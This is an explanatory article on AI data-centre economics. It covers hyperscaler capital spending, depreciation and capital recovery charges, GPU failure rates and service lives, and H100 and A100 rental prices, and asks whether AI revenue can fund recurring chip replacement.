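# Can AI Revenue Cover the Recurring Cost of Replacing Chips?

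## What is being bought, and who pays for it?

Chatbots, coding assistants and other AI services run in data centres, large buildings that hold thousands of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. AI chips, also called accelerators, do most of the calculation and can carry out very many simple operations at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google designs a rival, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A company needs AI chips to train a model, which means building it from data, and again each time someone asks the model a question. The capacity the chips supply is called compute, and companies sell it or use it by the hour.

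Spending on this equipment has risen steeply since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. The largest buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), known as the hyperscalers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of October. Across the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the hyperscalers' money buys machines they expect to use for about six years, whereas a railway or a power line lasts for decades.

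### From the user to the chipmaker

The money that might one day cover these costs comes from users, who pay AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for access to the models they train. Some users pay a monthly subscription. Businesses that build a model into their own software pay for each million tokens it handles, and a token is roughly one word. The developers spend part of this income on staff and much of the rest on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented that compute from cloud companies, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a study for the Bank of Italy by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026).

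Cloud companies own data centres and rent out the computers inside them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud hold about 65% of the world market. Smaller firms include Oracle and CoreWeave, a neocloud, meaning a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Customers can pay by the hour for each GPU or sign a contract committing them to a minimum amount each year. The rent has to cover the cloud company's electricity, payroll and, above all, hardware.

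The hardware money goes to Nvidia, to its smaller competitor AMD, and to Broadcom, which helps large data-centre owners design their own chips. These firms design chips but rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea to make them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then fit the chips into racks, the tall cabinets in a data centre. Few companies compete at each step, and Carpinelli and colleagues describe the hardware business as a set of oligopolies with high profit margins.

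In practice, the payments happen in nearly the reverse order. The cloud company pays for the chip first and collects rent on it over the following years, so it bears the risk that the user's money never arrives. The same money also counts as revenue more than once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user pays a developer $1.00, the developer pays a cloud company 60 cents of it, and the cloud company pays Nvidia 40 cents. Together the three firms report $2.00 of revenue, though the user paid only $1.00.

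Several firms operate at more than one step. Alphabet develops the Gemini models, rents out compute through Google Cloud and designs TPUs. It also sells complete TPU systems to other companies, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that these sales contributed meaningfully to its growth in the third quarter. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its own Maia 200 chip was running OpenAI's models and Microsoft's MAI models. Meta's data centres mainly serve its own apps, so much of the revenue from its AI chips is reported as advertising revenue, with no separate line for AI.

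The cloud companies also own shares in their customers. Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. A cloud company can put cash into a developer and get some of it back as rent. At Microsoft, this can account for only a limited share of cloud revenue, because nearly 90% of the $214 billion it earned from cloud services in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the leading model developers.

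### One chip in the accounts

A GPU costs between $25,000 and $40,000, according to Fortune (2026). Take one at the top of that range, and suppose that a cloud company rents it out for $20,000 a year and spends $4,000 a year on electricity and upkeep. (Both yearly figures are invented, and the example leaves out interest, tax and the rest of the building.)

The purchase is capital expenditure, money spent on assets that last, such as buildings, power equipment and servers. The company chooses a useful life for the chip, here five years, and subtracts $8,000 of the $40,000 price from its profit each year. This yearly expense is called depreciation. Recording it uses no cash, because the company paid for the chip when it bought it.

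Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations, before capital expenditure. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–5 | Five years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $20,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Electricity and upkeep | $4,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Operating cash flow | $16,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 |
| Capital expenditure | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
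| Free cash flow | −$24,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| Depreciation | $8,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit | $8,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |

Profit and free cash flow reach the same total over five years but differ in timing. In the first year the company reports a profit of $8,000 but spends $24,000 more than it takes in. To stay in business in year six, it needs another $40,000 for a new chip. That is replacement spending, the part of capital expenditure that renews old equipment without adding capacity.

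The outcome depends heavily on the chip earning for all five years. If nobody will rent it after the third year, the company has collected $48,000 on a $40,000 chip and is only $8,000 ahead. Its accounts have shown $24,000 of profit by then, and it must now write off the remaining $16,000 of the chip's cost that it has not yet depreciated. How long real chips keep earning is disputed.

In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft had operating cash flow of $55.4 billion and paid $35.8 billion for property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of $19.6 billion. When a company buys more every year, its capital expenditure is far above its depreciation, because most of the cost of its recent purchases has not yet been deducted from profit. Alphabet, for example, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation.

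### What a data centre costs

Nvidia sells many of its chips in ready-made racks. Carpinelli and colleagues priced one of these, the GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, takes up less than a square metre of floor and costs about $3 million. Including the land, the building and the supporting equipment, the total is about $4.5 million, or $62,500 per GPU.

| Part | Cost per rack | Share | Usual life |
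|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack, including the AI chips | $3.00 million | 67% | About six years in company accounts |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | 12% | Longer than servers; Alphabet's range for data centres is 7 to 40 years |
| Cooling | $0.38 million | 8% | As for electrical systems |
| Building | $0.24 million | 5% | 25 years at Microsoft |
| Land | $0.12 million | 3% | Does not depreciate |
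| Other | $0.24 million | 5% | Varies |

The estimate has no line for the network that connects the racks. Alphabet groups networking equipment with servers and says both generally have useful lives of six years. Its range of useful lives for data centres is wide, presumably because the category covers everything from pumps to concrete.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a different breakdown, by analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, who put mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total. The Bank of Italy figures from Carpinelli and colleagues put power and cooling at a fifth. The estimates differ partly because the Bank of Italy figures leave out dedicated power plants, while Bernstein's include generators and turbines, at about 6%.

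Large projects are usually measured in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of these servers, has priced a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. It would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. The racks would cost about $32 billion in total, or 69% of the price, which is close to the Bank of Italy's two thirds even though each rack costs three times as much.

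Electricity costs far less than the hardware. Foxconn expects a gigawatt site to use $1.3 billion of power a year, and puts depreciation on the hardware at six times that. The research organisation Epoch AI has modelled a one-gigawatt site with the older GB200 racks, and its assumptions about prices and usage imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion. The model's total cost, including a return for investors, is $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of roughly ten times the power bill.

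### How much the hyperscalers spend

The four hyperscalers spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, according to Fitzgerald. In 2025 they spent roughly $410 billion: about $130 billion at Amazon, $118 billion at Microsoft (over the calendar year), $91 billion at Alphabet and $72 billion at Meta. In October, Amazon forecast 2026 spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January, the four companies' forecasts for the year had totaled a little over $640 billion. By the end of September they had spent more than $515 billion, including $210 billion in the third quarter. All four expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

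These totals are less precise than they look because they depend on how companies classify leases. Most include finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases, and exclude operating leases, which they treat as ordinary rent. In July Microsoft extended the useful life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases and drop out of its capital expenditure, without any change in what is built. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance to about $175 billion for that reason. It cut the guidance again in October, to $170 billion, because other companies were late delivering capacity.

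Not all of the money is for AI, either. Amazon's spending also covers the warehouses and vehicles of its retail business. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65%, and it rents out plenty of ordinary computing too. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* that about three quarters of the $45.2 billion Microsoft spent in the same quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors. Microsoft says customers use this equipment for both AI and non-AI work. The large cloud companies also do not formally divide their revenue between AI and older services. Some of the increase in spending is inflation, since Microsoft's figure includes higher prices for memory and storage, which don't add any chips.

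The four companies can fund much of this spending from advertising, retail and older cloud services, so their continued buying does not show that AI covers its own costs. To do that, the money users pay for AI would have to cover staff and electricity, repay the price of the installed chips plus a return for the investors who funded them, and then buy the next set when those chips stop earning. The question is whether AI revenue is large enough to do this, or is growing fast enough to get there before the chips wear out or become outdated. A second question, which depends on the first, is whether the people buying these companies' shares and bonds are counting on that revenue or on much more than anyone has yet earned.

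## Is computing capacity more like infrastructure or a consumable?

Several analysts treat compute as a consumable because data centre owners have to replace their AI chips every few years. Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, writes in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) that steel mills and railway tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years, while AI hardware depreciates in about five and may be at its most profitable for only three. In an interview for Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (2026), he compared the hyperscalers to supermarkets that have to restock their shelves in a hurry.

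A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished in November 2025 warned that AI spending could change from a one-time cost into a huge recurring one. O'Shei (2026), in *AI infrastructure does not amortize like concrete*, responds to an essay by Matteo Raso, who spread $5 trillion of industry commitments over 20 years and arrived at a manageable $250 billion a year. O'Shei objects that GPUs need replacing about every four years, though he gives no source for that figure. If two thirds of the $5 trillion bought machines that lasted four years and the rest bought assets that lasted 20, the cost would be about $920 billion a year, before any return to investors.

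The argument holds only if chips make up most of the cost of a data centre, they lose most of their value within a few years, and competition forces owners to buy the next generation. Chips do seem to make up most of the cost. The Bank of Italy's figure for server racks is two thirds, and a McKinsey projection quoted by Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, gives about 60% for computing hardware.

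The evidence that older chips have lost value is weaker. Brightman relies on the fall in hourly rents for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation chip, from nearly $8 in 2024 to below $1 in early 2026. According to his endnote, the last figure is a spot price, the rate for spare capacity at short notice. But most renters sign contracts, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In November, Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in advertising this. Still, old chips plainly held their value in 2026, during a shortage that may not last.

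### What a short life adds to the yearly cost

Suppose a company buys an asset for $100 and its investors want a 10% return. The capital recovery charge is the equal yearly payment that returns both the $100 and the 10% by the end of the asset's life. A payment received in year *t* is worth less than the same payment today, by a factor of (1 + r)^t, where *r* is the required return. The charge is the payment that makes all the discounted payments add up to the purchase price. For an asset that lasts *L* years, it comes to this fraction of the price:

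r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

| Life of a $100 asset | Yearly cost of recovering the $100 alone | Yearly charge with a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | $2.50 | $10.23 |
| 15 years | $6.67 | $13.15 |
| 5 years | $20.00 | $26.38 |
| 3 years | $33.33 | $40.21 |

Brightman's comparison of depreciation periods overstates the gap in annual cost because it leaves out the return investors require. On a $100 asset that lasts 40 years, investors want a return of about $10 a year, and repaying the principal adds only 23 cents a year. On an asset that lasts five years, repayment is most of the annual charge. Shortening the life from 40 years to five therefore multiplies depreciation by eight but the full charge by only about 2.6.

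A data centre is part infrastructure and part consumable. If $67 of every $100 spent goes on racks that last five years and $33 on everything else, which lasts 15, the annual charge is about $22, of which the racks account for $18. If the racks last only three years, the charge rises to about $31. A data centre therefore has to earn two to three times as much each year per dollar invested as a 40-year railway. Chips also tend to earn most when they are new, so the early years have to bring in more than the average.

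Many ordinary businesses face similar depreciation. In the early 2010s, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that information systems lost about 35% of their value a year, compared with 32% for cars and taxis and 45% for nuclear fuel assemblies. A taxi firm can do well with cars that wear out quickly, provided that fares cover their replacements. A nuclear plant is perhaps a closer match, since it is also a long-lived building with a core that its owner keeps replacing. But chips make up a far larger share of a data centre's costs than fuel does of a nuclear plant's.

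A short life is no obstacle if the asset pays for itself sooner, and Carpinelli and colleagues estimated a payback period of about a year at the rental prices of October 2025. Brightman's own figures are also consistent with a quick payback. According to Tully, they show an H100 making $36,000 in its second year, a 137% return, and losing more than $4,400 in its fourth. The second-year profit alone is more than the roughly $30,000 that Kshirsagar gives as the price of an H100. The fourth-year loss appears only after Brightman deducts depreciation and an 8% charge for capital. The chip still covers its running costs, so its owner keeps it switched on. But the figures do show that a buyer in 2024 benefited from shortage prices, which whoever buys the replacement can't count on.

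### How much of the spending is replacement?

Brightman told Tully that most of the hyperscalers' spending was going to maintain their existing capital and about a third to expand it. He calculates that if AI hardware has a three-year economic life, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion then forecast for 2026 would be net investment. With a two-year life, it would be $125 billion.

The $213 billion seems to be the $650 billion minus a third of itself and a third of what the four companies spent in each of 2024 and 2025. The amount subtracted measures how much value the equipment loses in a year, which is a fair thing to measure, but it is not what the companies spend on replacements. About half of it is the first year's loss on machines bought in 2026, which nobody is replacing yet. The calculation also gives buildings and power equipment the same three-year life as chips.

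If everything lasted exactly three years, the companies would be replacing in 2026 what they bought in 2023. They spent $175 billion in 2023, about 27% of the 2026 forecast, so the other 73% would be expansion.

The low share of spending that goes to replacement is only partly reassuring, because it results from fast growth. A company that spends the same amount every year eventually spends all of it on replacement. If two thirds of the hyperscalers' latest planned spending for 2026 goes on machines, buying an equal value of new ones would cost nearly $500 billion. That bill would arrive in 2029 if the machines last three years and in 2032 if they last six. Carpinelli and colleagues think quick payback and the reuse of old chips address much of the concern about short lives, but they accept that frequent replacement holds down free cash flow while demand for compute stays high.

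### What earlier busts left behind

Brightman takes his figure of 40 to 45 years from US government statistics for industrial buildings. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts metalworking machinery separately from manufacturing buildings, so he is in effect comparing a steel mill's building with a data centre's contents. The buildings themselves have similar lifespans. *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers* (Semler, 2026) gives a data-centre building 30 to 60 years. Railways are still different, because so much of the money spent on them went into things that lasted.

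American railways outlived the companies that paid for them. The industry consolidated after a financial panic in 1873, and by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two thirds of the mileage. Track laid in the 1880s was still economically viable in the 1920s, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, and locomotives and wagons lasted 20 to 40 years. The owners struggled to pay their debts, while much of the benefit went to farmers, who could now reach distant markets.

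Telecoms followed a similar course after a 1996 law reshaped the industry. American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on copper, fibre and undersea cable. The crash cost US shareholders about $2 trillion, and half a million workers lost their jobs (Walsh, 2026, *The AI boom’s infrastructure problem*). Forty-seven local carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and buyers could pick up their fibre cheaply. The online shops, streaming services and cloud companies that used the network took shape between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, so some of the cable probably sat unused for a decade. The delay cost little because unused fibre draws no power and ages slowly, whereas chips left idle for ten years would be close to worthless.

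An AI bust would leave behind assets of more mixed value. The grid connections might be the most useful, because a new one takes five to seven years in many regions, according to Brightman. The value of the buildings is less certain. Their cooling and electrical systems last seven to 15 years, according to Semler, and are designed for the chips in use at the time. Five years ago an ordinary rack drew 5–10 kilowatts, AI racks now draw 100–250, and developers have proposed racks that need 600. Semler thinks many of these sites are too specialised to become warehouses and too remote for much else. He mentions a 54,000-square-foot underground site in Nebraska, formerly an AT&T communications centre, that recently went on sale for $7.95 million.

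Even so, the long-lived part of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending, at a quarter to a third of the total, would be $180–245 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but it may still approach what American telecom companies spent on their networks over several years.

Chips left over from an AI bust would probably keep some value, because they cost far less to run than they rent for today. Carpinelli and colleagues put the yearly running cost of a GB200 rack at $190,000, including electricity and maintenance. Spread over 72 GPUs running all year, that is about 30 cents per GPU-hour, against quoted rents of around $10.50 in October 2025. Someone who bought the rack from a bankrupt owner for very little could rent it out at a small fraction of today's rate and still make money, even after paying for staff and space. It therefore seems too gloomy to call a data centre full of two-year-old H100s "comparatively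 worthless", as Kshirsagar does when imagining a bust in 2027, or to expect a correction to leave "posh sheds, scrap metal and electricity bills", as Walsh does.

Kshirsagar makes a stronger case that new companies could not use such chips to compete with rivals that have current hardware, at least in training the most advanced models. The chips could still run smaller models, supplying cheap compute for some years, whereas the fibre served for decades. He also acknowledges that openly downloadable models might be a more lasting legacy of a bust.

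This benefits whoever owns the remaining chips. Surplus chips age out of the market, whereas surplus fibre lasted and weighed on the market for years. *The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI capacity gets halfway back to its normal level about seven quarters after a disturbance. Conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. A glut of compute would therefore probably be short, though painful for its owners.

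### Worn out or overtaken

A chip's working life can end because it fails or because a better chip makes it unprofitable to run. People often conflate the two when they argue about "replacement", but they have quite different consequences for what the owner must spend.

An owner whose chips break has to replace them or lose capacity. Replacing them costs less than the original purchase, because newer chips do more and the owner needs fewer of them to maintain the same capacity. Kshirsagar credits Nvidia's GB200 with answering users' requests four to five times as fast as an H100. How often chips fail is disputed. Kshirsagar cites an unnamed Google architect who estimated that heavily used GPUs last one to two years, and three at most. But Amin Vahdat, the head of Alphabet's AI infrastructure, has said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully used. Some H100 customers have renewed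 their contracts through 2028. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, puts the useful life of AWS's chips and servers at five to six years, and Brightman himself says that older chips rarely fail. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a general life of one or two years.

So his case depends on competition, and he gives two ways it could force replacement. The first is a shortage of electricity. A 50-megawatt data centre that already uses all its power cannot add chips, but if a new generation does twice the work per watt, the owner can double the site's compute by replacing the old ones. Keeping an old chip, even one that still earns money, then means giving up the larger sum a new one would earn in its place. The second is fear of falling behind. Microsoft needs AI to protect its office software and Alphabet to protect search, and each may sensibly decide that spending too little is riskier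 than spending too much. If they all do, they can end up with far more compute and no better profits. Similarly, telecom companies in the late 1990s each built capacity to avoid being left behind, and prices collapsed.

In 2026, competition led owners mostly to add new chips and keep the old ones. Buyers took up new chips quickly, and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026). But nobody would be paying double to keep a Hopper if those purchases were mainly replacing old chips. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still offer the best value for some training work, and old chips can also run models for users who do not need the fastest answers. Owners would replace more of their chips if sites ran out of power, or if demand for compute grew more slowly than the supply of new chips.

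Chip replacement driven by competition can at least stop. According to the column republished by Advisor Perspectives, hyperscalers can cut their spending and use their existing chips more intensively if demand disappoints. Neoclouds have less room to do this, since many have borrowed to buy chips and must repay the loans whatever the chips earn. And no hyperscaler can easily stop while the others keep buying. Brightman thinks today's spending will build lasting value only if demand outpaces obsolescence, prices rise to cover the full cost, power shortages ease and competition cools, all at the same time. That is probably too strict, since rents rose during 2026 even though power was still scarce and competition had not cooled.

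Compute is a consumable for budgeting purposes, because an owner who means to stay in the business has to earn about $26 to $40 a year on every $100 of chips, and then buy new ones, for as long as customers want up-to-date compute. It differs from fuel in that using a chip does not quickly use it up, and a quarter to a third of the money goes on things that can outlast several sets of chips. When the owner next has to buy depends less on when the chips break than on how good the new ones are and whether competitors are buying them.

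## How long does an AI chip keep earning money?

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts run from one year to ten, partly because they refer to different kinds of lifespan. A chip's physical life ends when it fails. Its service life is how long an owner keeps it in use, which can be shorter if the owner wants the space and power for something better. Its economic life ends when it stops earning more than it costs to run.

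### How often chips fail

The claim that chips last only one to three years is poorly sourced. Kshirsagar writes that technical analyses have converged on that range, which covers both wear and obsolescence. His only evidence on wear is a remark by the unnamed Google architect, who thought heat and electrical stress would make a GPU fail within a year or two if it was busy 60–70% of the time. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traced the remark to a single post from 2024. Neither Kshirsagar nor Zeoli gives a fleet size or a failure count to support it.

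A figure from Meta seems to support the architect. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. According to Zeoli's account of Meta's paper, faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stoppages and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. At that rate, those two causes would produce about nine stoppages a year for every hundred GPUs, which people often repeat as a 9% failure rate.

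But a chip that causes an interruption often goes back into use. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so a single error can halt all of them. Engineers then restart the job from its last saved copy. Zeoli says most GPU memory errors clear after a restart and a "row remap", in which the chip replaces a bad row of memory cells with a spare. The 9% is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on how fast Meta lost cards.

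Even that ceiling is far below what the architect's estimate implies. If H100s lasted two years on average and failed at a steady rate, Meta would have lost about 1,200 in those 54 days. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Meta's chips were fairly new and electronics may fail in large numbers only after years of service.

Records of actual replacements are scarcer. Zeoli reports that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois replaced six cards in its Delta cluster, among 448 A100s followed for 895 days and 608 H100s followed for 146 days. The yearly rates were 0.36% for the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, and 0.82% for the H100, which implies that four of the replaced cards were A100s and two were H100s. Two failures are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the true H100 rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The A100 rate is more reliable because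 it is based on about 1,100 card-years.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. This figure excludes other kinds of failure. Still, if heavy use destroyed GPUs within three years, Oak Ridge would have had to replace nearly all of them during those five and a half years.

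Failures cost an owner little at these rates. An H100 costs roughly $30,000, so a 1% annual failure rate costs an average of $300 per card each year, before any warranty. Even a 9% rate would cost $2,700, well below what an H100 has earned in a year.

### How long owners keep them

Cloud companies have kept GPUs for seven to nine years. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (2025) quotes another analyst's list of retirements at Microsoft's Azure. Azure scheduled machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips, released between 2014 and 2016, for retirement in August and September 2023. The V100 was due to follow in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on 21 September 2026, when the chip was nine years old by Zeoli's count. Zeoli gives the K80 about seven years in both clouds, somewhat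 less than Azure's dates suggest, perhaps because he counts from when customers could first rent one.

According to Zeoli, none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. But the dates overstate the typical chip's time in service, because they run from launch to the retirement of the last machine. A cloud company that bought some of its V100s in 2020 would have had only five years of use from them. The dates also don't show how busy the chips were towards the end, or what customers paid. Nvidia also has some influence over how long its chips stay useful. Version 13.0 of CUDA, the software that programs its GPUs, dropped the V100's generation in August 2025, a month before Azure's retirement date. Owners can keep using older versions, but the newest tools increasingly don't support their chips.

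Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, which are still fully used, are the favourite example of people who think fears about short chip lives are overblown. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) takes the example from a note by the research firm Alpine Macro, which also argued that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Full use is good evidence that the TPUs still work and that Google has jobs for them, but weaker evidence of what those jobs are worth. Google also has far fewer chips of that age to find work for than the industry will have in 2033 or 2034, when today's purchases will be as old.

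Publicly funded computing centres keep chips longest. At Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, GPUs do intensive work for five to six years and are busy 85–94% of the time, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). The centre then uses them for lighter work for several more years, so the paper spreads the emissions from making the chips over ten years. This lifespan is hard to reconcile with the architect's figure of one or two years at a lower workload. It is weaker evidence of how long chips keep earning money, because Jean Zay serves scientists and does not have to compete for customers with rivals that have newer machines.

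Commercial owners have a similar practice of handing chips down. MBI Deep Dives, an investment newsletter whose author had earlier worried about short lives, describes it as a cascade. The newest chips train the largest models, last year's answer users' questions, and older ones handle bulk work that nobody is waiting for. An A100 bought for training in 2021 might serve paying chatbot users in 2024 and process documents overnight in 2026. Cheap, openly downloadable models help, because they give the older chips something to run. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, found that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed one costs. (Ornn sells data on compute prices.)

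In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the deal to scarce power and older buildings. It is only one contract, but a customer's commitment to pay for a chip in its ninth year is the most important kind of evidence.

The best objection to this history is that Nvidia now releases new generations faster. Rihard Jarc, another newsletter author, whom MBI Deep Dives quotes, points out that the generations used to be 18 to 24 months apart and are now one year apart. In late 2025 the H100 was three years old but only one generation behind, so its staying power was weak evidence about chips that will be three generations behind at the same age. Jarc thinks a realistic life is one to two years. He also argues that two large customers,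 which charge users less than the computing costs, were using investors' money to hold up demand for H100s.

The H100 did better in 2026 than Jarc expected, but he may still be right about newer chips. The test will come when Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, is three or four years old.

### What an hour has cost

In the summer of 2023 an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour, according to Zeoli, but many customers paid much less. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives two price series for the chip. One is a composite of many providers' prices, in which the large clouds have the most weight, and the other is the typical range for a one-year contract.

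| Period | Composite, per GPU-hour | One-year contract, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

A customer who signed a one-year contract in late 2023 paid about $3, less than half the composite. Contract rents then fell by 43% to their low in October 2025, compared with 57% for the composite. By March 2026 the middle of the contract range had recovered to $2.35, while the composite had hardly moved. SemiAnalysis says posted prices often change only after contract prices do.

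No single price series runs through to December 2026, and the later ones disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that mid-October figure, from actual deals at neoclouds, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. In late November, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* listed the H100 at $3.10, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed it at $2.95, so the short-notice price going into December is about $3 an hour. The second EconoTimes report put the H200, essentially an H100 with more memory, at $6.88 after a rise of nearly 15% in a week. Such a wide gap between similar chips suggests that some of these indexes are based on few deals.

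The A100 has the longer price history. AWS charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of 18% a year by Zeoli's calculation. Silicon Data put the rent at $1.64 in November. The like-for-like decline was probably slower, because the 2020 figure is one large cloud's list price and the later figures come from a wider market. Zeoli estimates the cash cost of running an A100 at about 40 cents an hour, nearly all of it for data centre space, with five cents for electricity. On those numbers, a six-year-old A100 earns roughly three times what it costs to run.

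Rental prices for the oldest chips have fallen despite the shortage. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted on-demand prices at 75 providers. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020–2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so the ranking of the three groups matters more than the exact figures. This evidence suggests that a shortage can extend the earning life of a chip that is one or two generations old, but does much less for one from before 2020.

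### What moves the rent

Customers pay for work done, so if a new chip does *k* times as much work in an hour as an old one, the old one can rent for at most 1/*k* of the new one's price before customers switch. In October 2025 a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack rented for about $10.50 an hour. If it answers requests four to five times as fast as an H100, as claimed, an hour on the H100 was worth $2.10 to $2.60. Actual H100 rents that month were $1.70 on a one-year contract and $2.84 on the composite, so the rule works fairly well.

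Each new generation of chips normally pushes down rents on older ones, because it does more work per dollar of rent. In a shortage, customers bid up rents on the newest chips, which raises the limit on what older chips can rent for. Customers who can't get new chips at any price also rent older ones instead. This is how H100 rents could rise in 2026 even though much better chips were on sale.

According to SemiAnalysis, the shortage built up after demand jumped at the turn of the year, driven by image and video generation and by AI agents that work through long, multi-step tasks. Most people in the market had expected H100 rents to drop as Blackwell chips arrived. Memory contract prices were also heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier, which led server makers to raise their own prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators postponed or dropped projects as a result,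 and chips that would have eased the shortage never reached the market. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. AI developers renewed their leases on old clusters, which kept those chips off the market, and some renters sublet part of what they had.

Scarce electricity limits how many new chips can start running, which supports rents for all chips. But at a site with no spare power, keeping an old chip also means giving up the income a better one would earn in its place, which is the cost Brightman pointed to.

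*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects figures on what owners earn per megawatt, which allow a rough estimate of that cost. CoreWeave gets about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a megawatt can run about 700 of them. Rented round the clock at $2.95 an hour, they bring in roughly $18 million a year. Replacing them would add about $22 million a year and the new racks would cost perhaps $33 million, so the switch would pay for itself in a year and a half. But on five-year contracts the new chips would earn only $9.7–18.7 million a year per megawatt, at most about what the old ones make now. Scrapping working H100s makes sense only for an owner who expects today's short-term prices to last, or H100 rents to fall a long way.

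Many owners have to keep their old chips because buildings designed for the racks of five years ago can't take today's AI racks without new cooling and wiring. This is probably part of what Tom's Hardware means when it says older buildings keep A100s profitable.

### One H100, year by year

Zeoli models an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, a price that includes its share of the server, network and storage. He assumes that customers rent it 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, and that it costs 40 cents an hour to run. For the first three years he uses the short-notice rental prices of the time. For years four to six, which have barely begun, he assumes $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026. He leaves out the cost of capital, staff costs, taxes and any resale value.

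On these assumptions, the chip nets $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, then about $12,000 a year. The total is $101,000, and half of it comes from the first two years. The chip earns back its price in about 17 months.

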